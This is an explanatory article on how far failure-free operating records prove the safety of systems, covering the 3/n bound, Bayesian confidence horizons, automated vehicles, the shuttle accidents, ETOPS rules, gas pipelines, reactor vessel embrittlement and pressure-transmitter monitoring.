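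The inspector acknowledged that the chain of calculations was too complex to work out the combined effect of all its approximations, and that the results gave confidence that the rods would go in but no guarantee. EDF therefore relied on the gap between the cracking it forecast and the greater damage it had analysed. Only regular inspection could reduce the uncertainty about how the core was changing. But in May 2023 a fault in the control systems prevented a planned measurement of the width of a control rod channel at Heysham 2, and the next opportunity was at Torness in April 2024.

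Inspectors found the first three cracks in Torness's first reactor in February 2022. They found 46 in the sample they examined in April 2024 and 59 in March 2025. From the 2025 result, EDF estimated that the whole core had about 585, or about a third of the bricks in the central region. Inspectors found the first crack in the second reactor in May 2025. EDF says its safety case covers a core in which every central brick has cracked, and that the station tolerates earthquakes better than Hunterston B did. Peter Roche, a consultant and critic of nuclear power, argues that a difference in design could make the cracking worse.

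The forecasts have again caused concern. According to The Ferret, ONR found shortfalls in EDF's crack predictions for Torness in a June 2024 assessment and questioned the company's ability to predict the future state of the core, but still judged the risk tolerable. That November, ONR told EDF that graphite and other ageing problems should give it "pause for thought" before it extended the lives of its stations. Less than a week later, EDF postponed the planned closure of Torness from 2028 to 2030. In 2025 the company still considered March 2030 the most likely date, subject to review.

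## Calculating what failure-free operation proves

Inspectors can count the cracks in a reactor core, but many other systems, especially software, have nothing similar to count. Their owners instead cite a service record of thousands of uses without a failure. Statisticians have a simple formula for how much such a record proves.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system has an unknown probability $p$ of failing on each demand, where a demand is any occasion on which it has to work, such as a flight, an emergency shutdown or a mile of driving. The chance that it gets through $n$ demands without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To set a bound at 95 per cent confidence, an analyst finds the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

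$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the bound 3/n is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. A claim that the system fails at most once in 10,000 demands needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would then need about 47,000 demands.

The 95 per cent confidence means that a system worse than the bound would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The chance that this system is better than the bound need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what people knew about the system beforehand.

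### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that the demands are independent. If 30,000 demands came from 300 trips with 100 nearly identical demands each, they may provide little more evidence than 300 independent demands, and the bound rises towards 1 per cent. Errors that build up during a run also break this assumption. For example, no number of failure-free eight-hour runs of the Patriot would have tested its hundredth hour of continuous operation.

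The system also has to stay the same. A software update can remove a fault or add one, so strictly the count of failure-free operation restarts at zero after each update. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that a fatal crash during testing of an automated vehicle would force a redesign, which could make the earlier fatality data obsolete.

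The bound assumes that operators notice every failure. If they notice only half, it doubles to 6/n. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes, nobody can observe whether the vehicle would otherwise have crashed, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened, usually in simulation. A coarse log may also record that the monitor made a mistake but not whether it missed a hazard or raised a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad found that even assessors who try to use such data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

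Finally, the operational profile, meaning the mix of demands and their frequencies, has to stay the same. Putting the system to a new use usually changes that profile.

### When the mix of demands changes

Suppose 1 per cent of the 30,000 clean demands, or 300, were of a rare type, such as driving in snow. The bound for that type is 3/300, or 1 per cent. If half of the demands in the new use are of this type, the overall bound rises fiftyfold, from 0.01 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, although the system has not changed and has never failed.

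The calculation works for any number of types. A clean record is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to three expected failures, and in the worst case all three belong to the type whose share is about to grow most. If $w_i$ is the share of type $i$ in the record and $w'_i$ its share in the new use, then:

$$\text{new bound} \approx \frac{3}{n} \times \max_i \frac{w'_i}{w_i}$$

The largest ratio in the example is 50 per cent to 1 per cent, which gives the factor of fifty. If the new use includes a type of demand that never occurred before, that type's old share is zero and the record gives no bound.

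The owner needs 15,000 failure-free demands of the rare type to restore the claim of 1 in 10,000, and has 300. The other 14,700 could come from a test that concentrates on snow. The ordinary demands in the record still count, so the owner does not have to repeat them.

All this requires knowing which differences between demands matter. Aircraft engineers can convert hard flying into equivalent hours because they know how stress damages metal. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote that software engineers had no comparable way to characterise how much stress an environment puts on a program, so they could not use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another. A partial solution is to estimate a separate failure probability for each situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) does for machine-learning components.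 This helps only if the definitions of the situations capture whatever makes the component fail.

### Requirements too strict to test

The requirement most often quoted for critical systems on airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this is not unreasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. But by the 3/n rule, demonstrating that a system meets this requirement takes three billion hours of failure-free operation with the system unchanged.

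In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would have to wait for even one failure of a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
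| 10,000 | 114 years |

The two NASA researchers noted that such systems are so expensive that more than ten copies can rarely be tested at once. Testing faster than real time helps only when a system receives inputs infrequently. If a computer receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the wait falls to about 16 days. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing it at that rate would save no time.

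Another idea is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six fixes. The requirement was about 3 in 10¹⁵. If the trend continued, the program would meet it after programmers removed 23 faults, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

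Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, and programmers remove them early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also worked out what a clean record implies for someone with no prior opinion about the system. After a failure-free period $t_0$, the chance of a further failure-free period $t$ is:

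$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and only about a 10 per cent chance of running another 9,000. In general, a failure-free record by itself gives only even odds of running without failure for about as long again, which is a useful check on any proposal to extend a system's life.

### How far automated vehicles would have to drive

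In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same statistics to automated cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles an automated fleet would have to drive to establish three different claims at 95 per cent confidence:

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
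|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (if none occur in the test) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 per cent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Because crashes are more common than deaths, a record can be good evidence about crashes long before it is about deaths. Regulators can also use records of engine shutdowns on airliners, because these are fairly common too.

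Derek Jones, who writes on software engineering, objected that a fleet of 100 cars is an arbitrary choice. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation, not whether a vehicle already in mass operation has proved safe. The larger fleet produces the evidence sooner, but only by exposing the public to the cars before that evidence exists.

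Strigini also conceded that it is normally wrong to assume that the car and the traffic stay the same. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails under the most favourable assumptions must be too optimistic in reality.

### Adding what was known beforehand

The 3/n bound uses only the operating record. In practice, developers also check an automated car's code, run simulations and drive the car on a closed track before putting it on the road. *Bayesian inference* combines this prior evidence with operating experience. The assessor first states how probable each possible failure rate is, then updates those probabilities as the record grows.

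Nobody can justify a complete set of such probabilities, and a convenient guess can determine the answer without anyone noticing. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as a 90 per cent chance that the failure rate is below some figure, and then calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that statement.

Researchers at City, University of London, have done most of this work. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) report in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that the 275 million miles without a death could fall to 69 million if the developer were 90 per cent confident, before road testing, that the cars were 100 times safer than the target. That much confidence would be remarkable for a new kind of car, and 69 million miles is still a long test.

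An example from a workshop talk by Strigini (2025) shows how prior doubt limits a safety claim. Suppose 90 per cent of newly certified airliner types have at most a one in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, and the other 10 per cent have a one in 100 chance. A passenger on a brand-new type, who can't tell which kind it is, faces a risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the chance that certification went wrong. After 500 flights without an accident, the risk falls to about 7 in a million, because a bad type would probably have had an accident by then.

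That assumes the bad types all have the same accident rate. If the rate could be anything, the worst case after $n$ clean flights is a type that crashes about once in $n$ flights, which is dangerous but still low enough that it could have had no accidents so far. After 1,000 clean flights, the risk on the next flight could then be as high as about one in 25,000. This is far lower than the 3/n bound of one in 333, although the two are different measures, and the improvement depends entirely on the 90 per cent being right.

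### Extending operation step by step

Bishop and colleagues use the method to calculate how much further the owner can go, given the operation so far, while keeping the chance of any mishap below a chosen level. They call this the *confidence horizon*, and calculating it is a more modest aim than establishing lifetime safety.

In the simplest version the assessor gives one number, the prior probability that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. Suppose this is 82 per cent, and the owner wants to operate for as long again as the system already has. The worst case is close to a fault with an even chance of appearing in each of the two periods:

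- Before operation began, the chance of having such a fault was 18 per cent. The chance of having it and getting through the first period was 9 per cent.
- After the clean first period, the chance that the fault is present is 9 / (82 + 9), or about 10 per cent.
- The fault has an even chance of appearing in the second period, so the risk of a mishap is about 5 per cent.

A more frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a rarer one would probably stay hidden for the second period too. Bishop and colleagues calculated the prior confidence that an owner needs for longer and shorter extensions:

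| Future operation as a multiple of past operation | For a 10% risk of a mishap | For a 5% risk | For a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

To justify a short extension, the owner needs much less prior confidence than they end up claiming. If the future operation is to last 100 times as long as the past operation, the failure-free record adds almost nothing, and the owner has to start out about as confident as the final claim requires.

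The horizon is measured in total operation, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. With 92 per cent prior confidence and a 5 per cent risk, one failure-free year supports five more for a fleet of fixed size. If vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time and reaches six times its present level after √6 (about 2.45) times as long. One failure-free year then supports only about 1.45 more. If a mine runs five automated vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, the fleet reaches the horizon in about 10 months. If the mine instead adds three a month for the first year, the fleet takes more than 15 months. The owner can therefore control risk through the rate of expansion as well as the vehicle's design.

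This is a good argument for learning from operation. For some systems, no affordable test can supply the evidence, and gradual deployment lets evidence accumulate while exposure is small. The total risk is also not simply the sum of the risks of each step. If there really is a 92 per cent chance that the design has no dangerous fault, the chance that such a fault ever causes a mishap is at most 8 per cent, however many steps the owner takes.

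But the first step has no earlier record to support it, so it depends entirely on the prior evidence. Bishop and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from good development practice, extensive verification, simulation, track tests and results from similar systems, but they do not say how much confidence these should give. Early Space Shuttle software and the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket both went through expensive development and verification. Yet the Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as further cases in which safety assessments before operation were badly wrong.

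A developer's past successes also support less confidence than one might expect. A formula in Littlewood and Strigini's paper gives a method that has succeeded in all of $n$ projects a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of succeeding in the next, if nothing else is known. Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or 92 per cent. That would be just enough for the five-fold extension, but only if every earlier project was similar and produced a system with no dangerous fault.

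A simple safety monitor on a mine vehicle could plausibly be free of dangerous faults, but Bishop and colleagues do not expect this of a car that drives anywhere on public roads. For such a car, the assessor can use a very low failure rate as an approximation to zero. In their example, a developer is 80 per cent confident that its test cars cause at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and accepts a 10 per cent risk of a mishap during testing. It can run one car for a month, then three, then nine. The approximation holds only for roughly the first 100 car-months, or a million kilometres.

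*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of future failure-free operation from collections of possible prior beliefs. Assessors still have to justify the beliefs they put in. The 2022 method also treats the profile and the system as fixed, so it covers an update or a new environment only if the developer can show that the change makes things no worse. A single mishap removes all confidence, which is reasonable early on but makes the method unsuitable for a large fleet that will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe.

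Passengers and passers-by bear the risk during the early steps, while later users benefit from the evidence. Strigini mentions a report from RAND, a research organisation, that favoured rapid adoption of automated vehicles so that roads would become much safer sooner. He treats the transfer of risk from future users to present ones as an ethical question, which cannot be answered with statistics.

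### Challenger: 24 flights and a damaged seal

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle when Challenger broke up after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Twenty-four clean flights bound the probability of loss at:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 0.12$$

The record was therefore compatible with a loss on about one flight in eight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He wrote that estimates of the risk ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000 from management. Proving management's figure from flights alone would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss. The record could not settle the disagreement either, because 24 clean flights had a 79 per cent chance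 of occurring at the engineers' figure and an almost 100 per cent chance at management's.

The record was flawed in one respect. Hot gas had escaped through a solid-fuel booster joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. On several earlier flights, gas had eroded the rings, although the design did not allow for any erosion. On one flight the erosion was a third of the ring's radius deep. In a test, rings had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three.

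Feynman rejected this reasoning. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. A safety factor describes how far a system can go beyond the conditions its designers understand, and nobody understood the erosion well. The mathematical model was a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value, so nothing guaranteed that the erosion on the next flight would also stop at a third.

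When inspectors find unexpected damage and the system survives, operators can mistakenly count the survival as evidence of safety. NASA did this with each flight that survived O-ring damage, and kept flying. After the unexpected cracking at Hunterston B, EDF kept the reactor shut until it had a new safety case.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how this happened in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, first found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and recorded the decision through the official review process. When more damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted, so the standard moved a little each time. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. In her account, people followed the safety rules rather than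 knowingly breaking them to meet a schedule, and each decision looked reasonable next to the previous one. A trigger level fixed before the first flight would have given them a standard independent of earlier decisions.

The launch also changed the operational profile. The air temperature was about 2°C, roughly 8 degrees colder than at any previous launch, and cold rubber takes longer to spring back and seal a gap. According to the commission, seals had heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 19°C or above. Under the change-of-profile formula, the record provided no bound for a launch as cold as Challenger's. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching at temperatures below those of earlier flights. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's management withdrew the advice. In effect, the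 engineers had to prove the danger of a cold launch that nobody had shown to be safe.

### Columbia: foam strikes

After the loss of Challenger, the shuttle flew 87 times without another loss, which puts an upper bound of about 3.4 per cent on the probability of loss per flight. On the next mission, in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch and hit Columbia's left wing. Hot gas entered through the damage during re-entry on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

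The specification did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on most flights for which NASA had pictures. The shuttles had come home each time, and NASA had gradually come to treat the strikes as damage to repair between flights. It knew foam could damage the heat-resistant tiles, but it had not tested what a large piece would do to the panels on the front edge of the wing. After the accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at such a panel in a test, and it made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

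By the end of the programme in 2011, the shuttle had flown 135 missions and NASA had lost two vehicles, about one per 67 flights. This was close to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

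## What regulators accept in place of a test

NASA judged the shuttle's record itself, but airlines, pipeline companies and nuclear operators have to convince an outside regulator. Published rules set out which evidence the regulator will accept. This section covers four American examples: airliners on long ocean routes, old gas pipelines, ageing reactor vessels and the pressure sensors in nuclear plants.

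### Twin-engine airliners far from an airport

If one engine of a twin-engine airliner stops over an ocean, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the other. American rules therefore kept such aircraft within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at single-engine cruising speed in still air. The FAA calls permission to fly further out ETOPS, now short for "extended operations". The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the permitted diversion time rose:

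| Year | Longest permitted diversion |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 75 minutes, in the Caribbean |
| 1985 | 120 minutes |
| 1988 | 180 minutes |
| 2000 | 207 minutes, on some North Pacific flights |
| 2007 | 240 minutes or more, in specified regions |

Twin-engine ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month worldwide in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004.

Losing both engines is too rare to measure safety by, so the FAA counts in-flight shutdowns of single engines. It divides the shutdowns over the latest 12 months by the engine-hours in the same period. A twin-engine aircraft that flies for ten hours adds 20 engine-hours. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets limits for the world fleet of an aircraft and engine type, and these get stricter as the diversion time increases. *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, in the online federal code (eCFR), gives slightly looser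 figures for individual airlines. An airline that exceeds its figure must review its whole operation for common causes and report to the FAA within 30 days.

| Diversion time | World-fleet limit (shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours) | Figure that triggers an airline's review |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A simple calculation shows why the limits are so low. If each engine shuts down at a rate of $r$ per hour, independently of the other, then on a flight of $T$ hours with a possible diversion of $d$ hours:

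$$P(\text{both engines lost}) \approx 2rT \times rd$$

For a ten-hour flight and a three-hour diversion, a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours gives about one double failure in 42 million flights, and a rate of 0.01 gives one in 167 million. Halving the shutdown rate cuts the risk to a quarter, so an airline could double the diversion time and still have half the original risk.

European authorities preferred a sliding scale, from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for a ten-hour one. The FAA chose 0.01 for everything beyond 180 minutes, so that engine reliability would no longer determine how far an aircraft could go. The limit then comes from other equipment, such as the cargo fire suppression system, which has to last for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes.

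### Two routes to approval

A manufacturer can earn approval through service experience. The world fleet must have flown at least 250,000 engine-hours, although the FAA may accept fewer if other evidence compensates. The manufacturer lists every shutdown and its cause, and must usually show a fix that prevents a recurrence.

The shutdown count alone would be weak evidence. A fleet that flew 250,000 engine-hours in a year could have two shutdowns and stay below the strictest limit, at 0.008 per 1,000 engine-hours. At 95 per cent confidence, two shutdowns are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.025, two and a half times the limit. The FAA therefore relies on the manufacturer's work on causes as well as on the rate. It also still requires a flight test in which the crew must complete a diversion with one engine off and the worst system failures that could plausibly occur in service.

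The other route, which the FAA introduced with the Boeing 777, lets a new aircraft fly long routes from its first day in service. The manufacturer replaces the missing experience with tests:

- It has to show that it has corrected relevant problems from its earlier aircraft.
- It runs a complete engine installation through an endurance test, then takes it apart and inspects every component.
- If the aircraft depends on its auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity, the manufacturer runs one for 3,000 cycles and takes that apart too.
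- It flies the aircraft on missions of the maximum length with diversions of the maximum length. At least two of the single-engine diversions must use the same engine at maximum continuous thrust, the highest power it may sustain without a time limit.

After approval, the manufacturer has to report and resolve problems under a special tracking system for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours. A third route combines experience and testing. With 15,000 engine-hours of experience, the manufacturer can skip the long demonstration flights, but the FAA still requires the endurance test, the teardown and the basic diversion test, no matter how many hours the manufacturer has.

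The airline also needs its own permission. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for ETOPS and Polar Operations*, an airline that wants to go beyond 240 minutes must have operated for 24 months with authority for at least 180 minutes, including 12 months at 240 with the same type of aircraft and engine. It must also monitor the condition of its engines to ensure that each one keeps enough margin in speed and exhaust temperature to power the aircraft alone through a long diversion.

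### When the FAA reduces the diversion time

Small airlines worried that they would lose their permission after a single shutdown. The FAA gave an example of two fleets whose aircraft fly ten hours a day. A fleet of 100 twins accumulates 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns while staying below 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. A fleet of ten accumulates 73,000, so one shutdown raises its rate to 0.014 for the next 12 months. The FAA therefore promised not to revoke an airline's permission solely because of a high rate. It may shorten the diversion time or withdraw permission if several shutdowns share a cause or result from a systemic problem at the airline.

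A problem with the aircraft type can also reduce the limit, as happened to some Boeing 787s in April 2018. Several of their Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines had failed during the previous year, and inspectors had found cracked blades in others. Rolls-Royce then discovered that certain compressor blades could vibrate at their natural frequency when the engine ran at high thrust at some temperatures and altitudes, and that this vibration fatigued the metal.

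When one engine stops in cruise, the crew normally increases the other to maximum continuous thrust. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains that a long diversion would therefore put the remaining engine in the condition that made it likely to fail, especially if its blades had already cracked. The FAA cut the diversion limit for some Rolls-Royce-powered 787s from 330 to 140 minutes, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). The agency acted without the usual public comment period and gave operators three days to change their flight manuals.

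The formula above uses the same failure rate $r$ for both engines. If the diversion makes the second engine 100 times more likely to fail, the risk of losing both is also 100 times higher. Yet the fleet's shutdown rate may hardly change, because engines seldom run for hours at the thrust a diversion requires. The fleet's record came mostly from ordinary flying, so it contained little evidence about how engines perform in a long diversion. Even the two diversions required for early approval could miss a vibration that occurs only in certain conditions and does its damage gradually.

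### Gas pipelines without adequate test records

On 9 September 2010 a gas pipeline ruptured under San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The line's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, had installed that section in 1956. The section contained short pieces with seams welded only partway through the wall, but the company's records described the pipe as seamless.

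Nobody had pressure-tested the section. The 1970 federal pipeline rules let operators keep running older lines at up to the highest pressure the lines had reached in the previous five years. This line's limit was 400 psi, and the line burst at about 386 psi after 54 years in service. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a water pressure test would probably have exposed the bad pipe. The company had assessed the section a year before the rupture, but its method was designed to find external corrosion and could not detect a defective seam.

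Congress and the safety board both called for changes. The 2019 rule, which PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* sets out, requires operators to *reconfirm* the maximum pressure of previously untested lines. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maximum allowable operating pressure reconfirmation* also covers lines in populated or otherwise sensitive areas if the records behind their pressure limit are not "traceable, verifiable, and complete". As PHMSA adopted it, the rule offers six methods:

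- Test the pipe with pressure of at least 1.25 times the operating limit, or a higher multiple where more people live nearby.
- Lower the pressure. The new limit is the highest pressure that the line sustained in the five years before October 2019, divided by the same multiple.
- Carry out an *engineering critical assessment*, which calculates the strength of the pipe from its material and the defects that remain in it.
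- Replace the pipe.
- On lines whose failure would affect only a small area, make a smaller pressure cut and add frequent patrols and leak surveys.
- Use another technology, after notifying PHMSA and giving it the chance to object.

When an operator lowers a pipe's pressure, its past operation at the higher pressure serves as a kind of test. If the test pressure must be 1.25 times the operating pressure, a pipe that recently ran at 800 psi may continue at 640 psi. The same record would not justify running it at 800 psi, although the 1970 rules allowed this.

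### When inspection can replace the pressure test

The engineering critical assessment is the closest the rule comes to accepting monitoring instead of a test. eCFR defines it as a documented analysis based on fracture mechanics, the theory of when cracks grow. The operator usually starts with in-line inspection, in which gas pushes an instrument through the pipe to measure the wall. The instruments must be able to detect metal loss, dents and cracks, including cracks in the seams.

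The operator then digs up the pipe at some of the defects and compares their real sizes with the instrument's readings. For the strength calculation, it must assume the worst size that the instrument's tolerance allows. If the instrument reports a crack 2 mm deep and is accurate to within 1 mm, the engineers assume 3 mm. They also need the strength and toughness of the steel. If the records are missing, they must measure these properties on the pipe or samples of it.

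The engineers then calculate the pressure at which the worst remaining defect would fail and divide it by the multiple used for a pressure test. If the defect would fail at 1,000 psi and the multiple is 1.25, the limit is 800 psi. The assessment is thus meant to provide the same margin as a pressure test, but the margin is calculated rather than demonstrated.

A pressure test loads every defect in the section, including any that no instrument would identify, but reveals nothing about a crack that just survives. Inspection can locate that crack and let the operator repair it years before it becomes dangerous. However, if the instrument misses a type of defect, the calculation is wrong by an unknown amount. Inspection also depends on knowing what to look for, which would have been difficult at San Bruno because the owner did not know what kind of pipe it had.

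Permission on this basis also needs renewal. Operators must reassess pipelines in the most sensitive areas at least every seven years. Where cracks could grow, they must repeat the calculation before half the predicted remaining life has passed. If they find a defect that is too serious, they must repair it or reduce the pressure.

The 2019 rule gave operators until July 2028 to complete half the affected mileage and until July 2035 for the rest. The section changed again in late July or early August 2026, according to eCFR's *Maximum allowable operating pressure reconfirmation*, so operators should check the current text before choosing a method.

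### Pipelines with more people living nearby

The class-location rule of January 2026 deals with a different problem, since the pipe may have good records and a valid test. In a later correction, the U.S. Department of Transportation explains that operators may use the rule's integrity-management option to confirm or restore an eligible line's pressure, and clarifies the terms for restoring it.

PHMSA based the option on its special permits. According to the Federal Register, more than 45 operators received such permits over two decades, and no segment under a permit failed. How much this proves depends on the total length of pipe and how long it ran. Suppose the permits covered 200 miles for an average of ten years, or 2,000 mile-years, and ordinary pipelines fail once in 10,000 mile-years. Even if the permit conditions had no effect, the chance of seeing no failures would be 82 per cent.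 By the 3/n rule, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 15 times the ordinary rate.

The conditions are better evidence than the clean record, because inspecting for known kinds of damage and repairing it removes causes of failure. A thicker pipe or a lower pressure would also protect against unforeseen causes, and the operator gives up that protection. The eligibility criteria limit this loss by including a pressure test. Under the new option, an operator can skip a test at the higher pressure for the new class, but pipe that has never been tested is not eligible.

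### Reactor vessels: a test that runs ahead of service

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first licenses a power reactor for 40 years and can renew the licence for 20 years at a time, to 60 and then 80. Operators can replace most large components, but replacing the steel vessel that holds the core is not practical. Neutrons from the core gradually make the vessel's steel more brittle. The main danger from this in a pressurised water reactor is an accident in which cold emergency water chills the vessel's inner wall while the vessel is still under pressure. A small existing flaw could then suddenly spread through the steel.

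Nobody can break the vessel to see how brittle it has become. Before the reactor starts up, engineers therefore place capsules of samples inside it, made from the same plates and welds as the vessel. They hang the capsules closer to the core than the wall is, so the samples receive neutrons faster. The *lead factor* describes how much faster:

$$\text{lead factor} = \frac{\text{neutron dose rate at the samples}}{\text{highest dose rate at the inner wall}}$$

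With a lead factor of 2, samples that have spent 30 years in the reactor have received the dose the wall will have received after 60 years, provided the reactor keeps running in much the same way. After 40 years, the samples have received the wall's 80-year dose. American standards recommend a lead factor between 1 and 3. A higher factor would give results sooner, but steel that receives its dose very quickly may age slightly differently from steel that receives it slowly.

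Operators remove the capsules one at a time over the life of the plant. In a laboratory, technicians strike small notched bars with a heavy pendulum and measure how much energy each absorbs as it breaks. They repeat this at different temperatures to find the point at which the steel changes from brittle to tough. Radiation raises this temperature. The NRC's long-standing formula for the increase is:

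$$\Delta T = C \times f^{\,0.28 - 0.10 \log_{10} f}$$

Here $f$ is the dose in units of 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre, and $C$ depends mainly on the copper and nickel in the steel. A vessel that reaches $f = 3$ at 60 years would reach $f = 4$ at 80. According to the formula, the extra 20 years raise $\Delta T$ by only about 5 per cent.

The operator adds $\Delta T$ and a safety margin to the steel's original transition temperature, then compares the total with a fixed limit. The limit is about 132°C for plates and for welds that run along the vessel, and 149°C for welds around it. For example, steel that started at −10°C, with a $\Delta T$ of 80°C and a margin of 30°C, has a total of 100°C, which is well below both limits. A plant whose forecast exceeds the limit must stop operating unless it reduces the dose to the wall, justifies continued operation with a more detailed analysis that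 the NRC accepts, or heat-treats the vessel to restore its toughness.

The capsules sit inside a working reactor, but their samples are tested destructively, and the results arrive before the vessel reaches the same dose. A good set of capsules therefore gives early information about a vessel without relying on another reactor. At Hunterston, EDF relied on a more heavily cracked reactor for that information, and Reactor 3 eventually had no such reactor ahead of it. The samples show only how the steel has changed, so operators also inspect the vessel's welds for flaws with ultrasound, normally every ten years.

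The method fails if operators do not have the samples tested in time. In 2022 NRC staff warned that the formula can underestimate embrittlement at very high doses, and that operators had postponed removing some capsules, which delayed the data needed to correct the formula. A lack of sample results can also lead to a plant's closure. Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts was due to be the first pressurised water reactor to go through licence renewal, but its owner had few sample results and did not know the composition of some welds. The reactor shut down in October 1991 after the NRC questioned the vessel's strength, and the owner decided not to restart it.

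### Pressure transmitters: monitoring within the tested limits

Nuclear plants use transmitters to measure pressure, water level and flow, and some of their signals trigger an emergency shutdown. A transmitter's readings can gradually drift from the true value. Technicians traditionally check it when the plant shuts down to refuel, by applying known pressures across its range and correcting any error. They find nothing to correct in many of these checks, which take time and expose workers to radiation.

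Online monitoring identifies which transmitters need a physical check. Plants have several transmitters for each important quantity, and the American Nuclear Society's *Online monitoring technology to extend calibration intervals of nuclear plant pressure transmitters* describes how engineers compare each one with the average of its group. Suppose four transmitters read 155.0, 155.1, 154.9 and 156.2 bar. The average is 155.3 bar, so the fourth is 0.9 bar above it and the others are at most 0.4 bar below it. If the limit is 0.6 bar, the engineers schedule a physical check for only the fourth.

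The comparison has several blind spots. If one of $n$ transmitters drifts by $d$, it also pulls the average, and its deviation is only:

$$d\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

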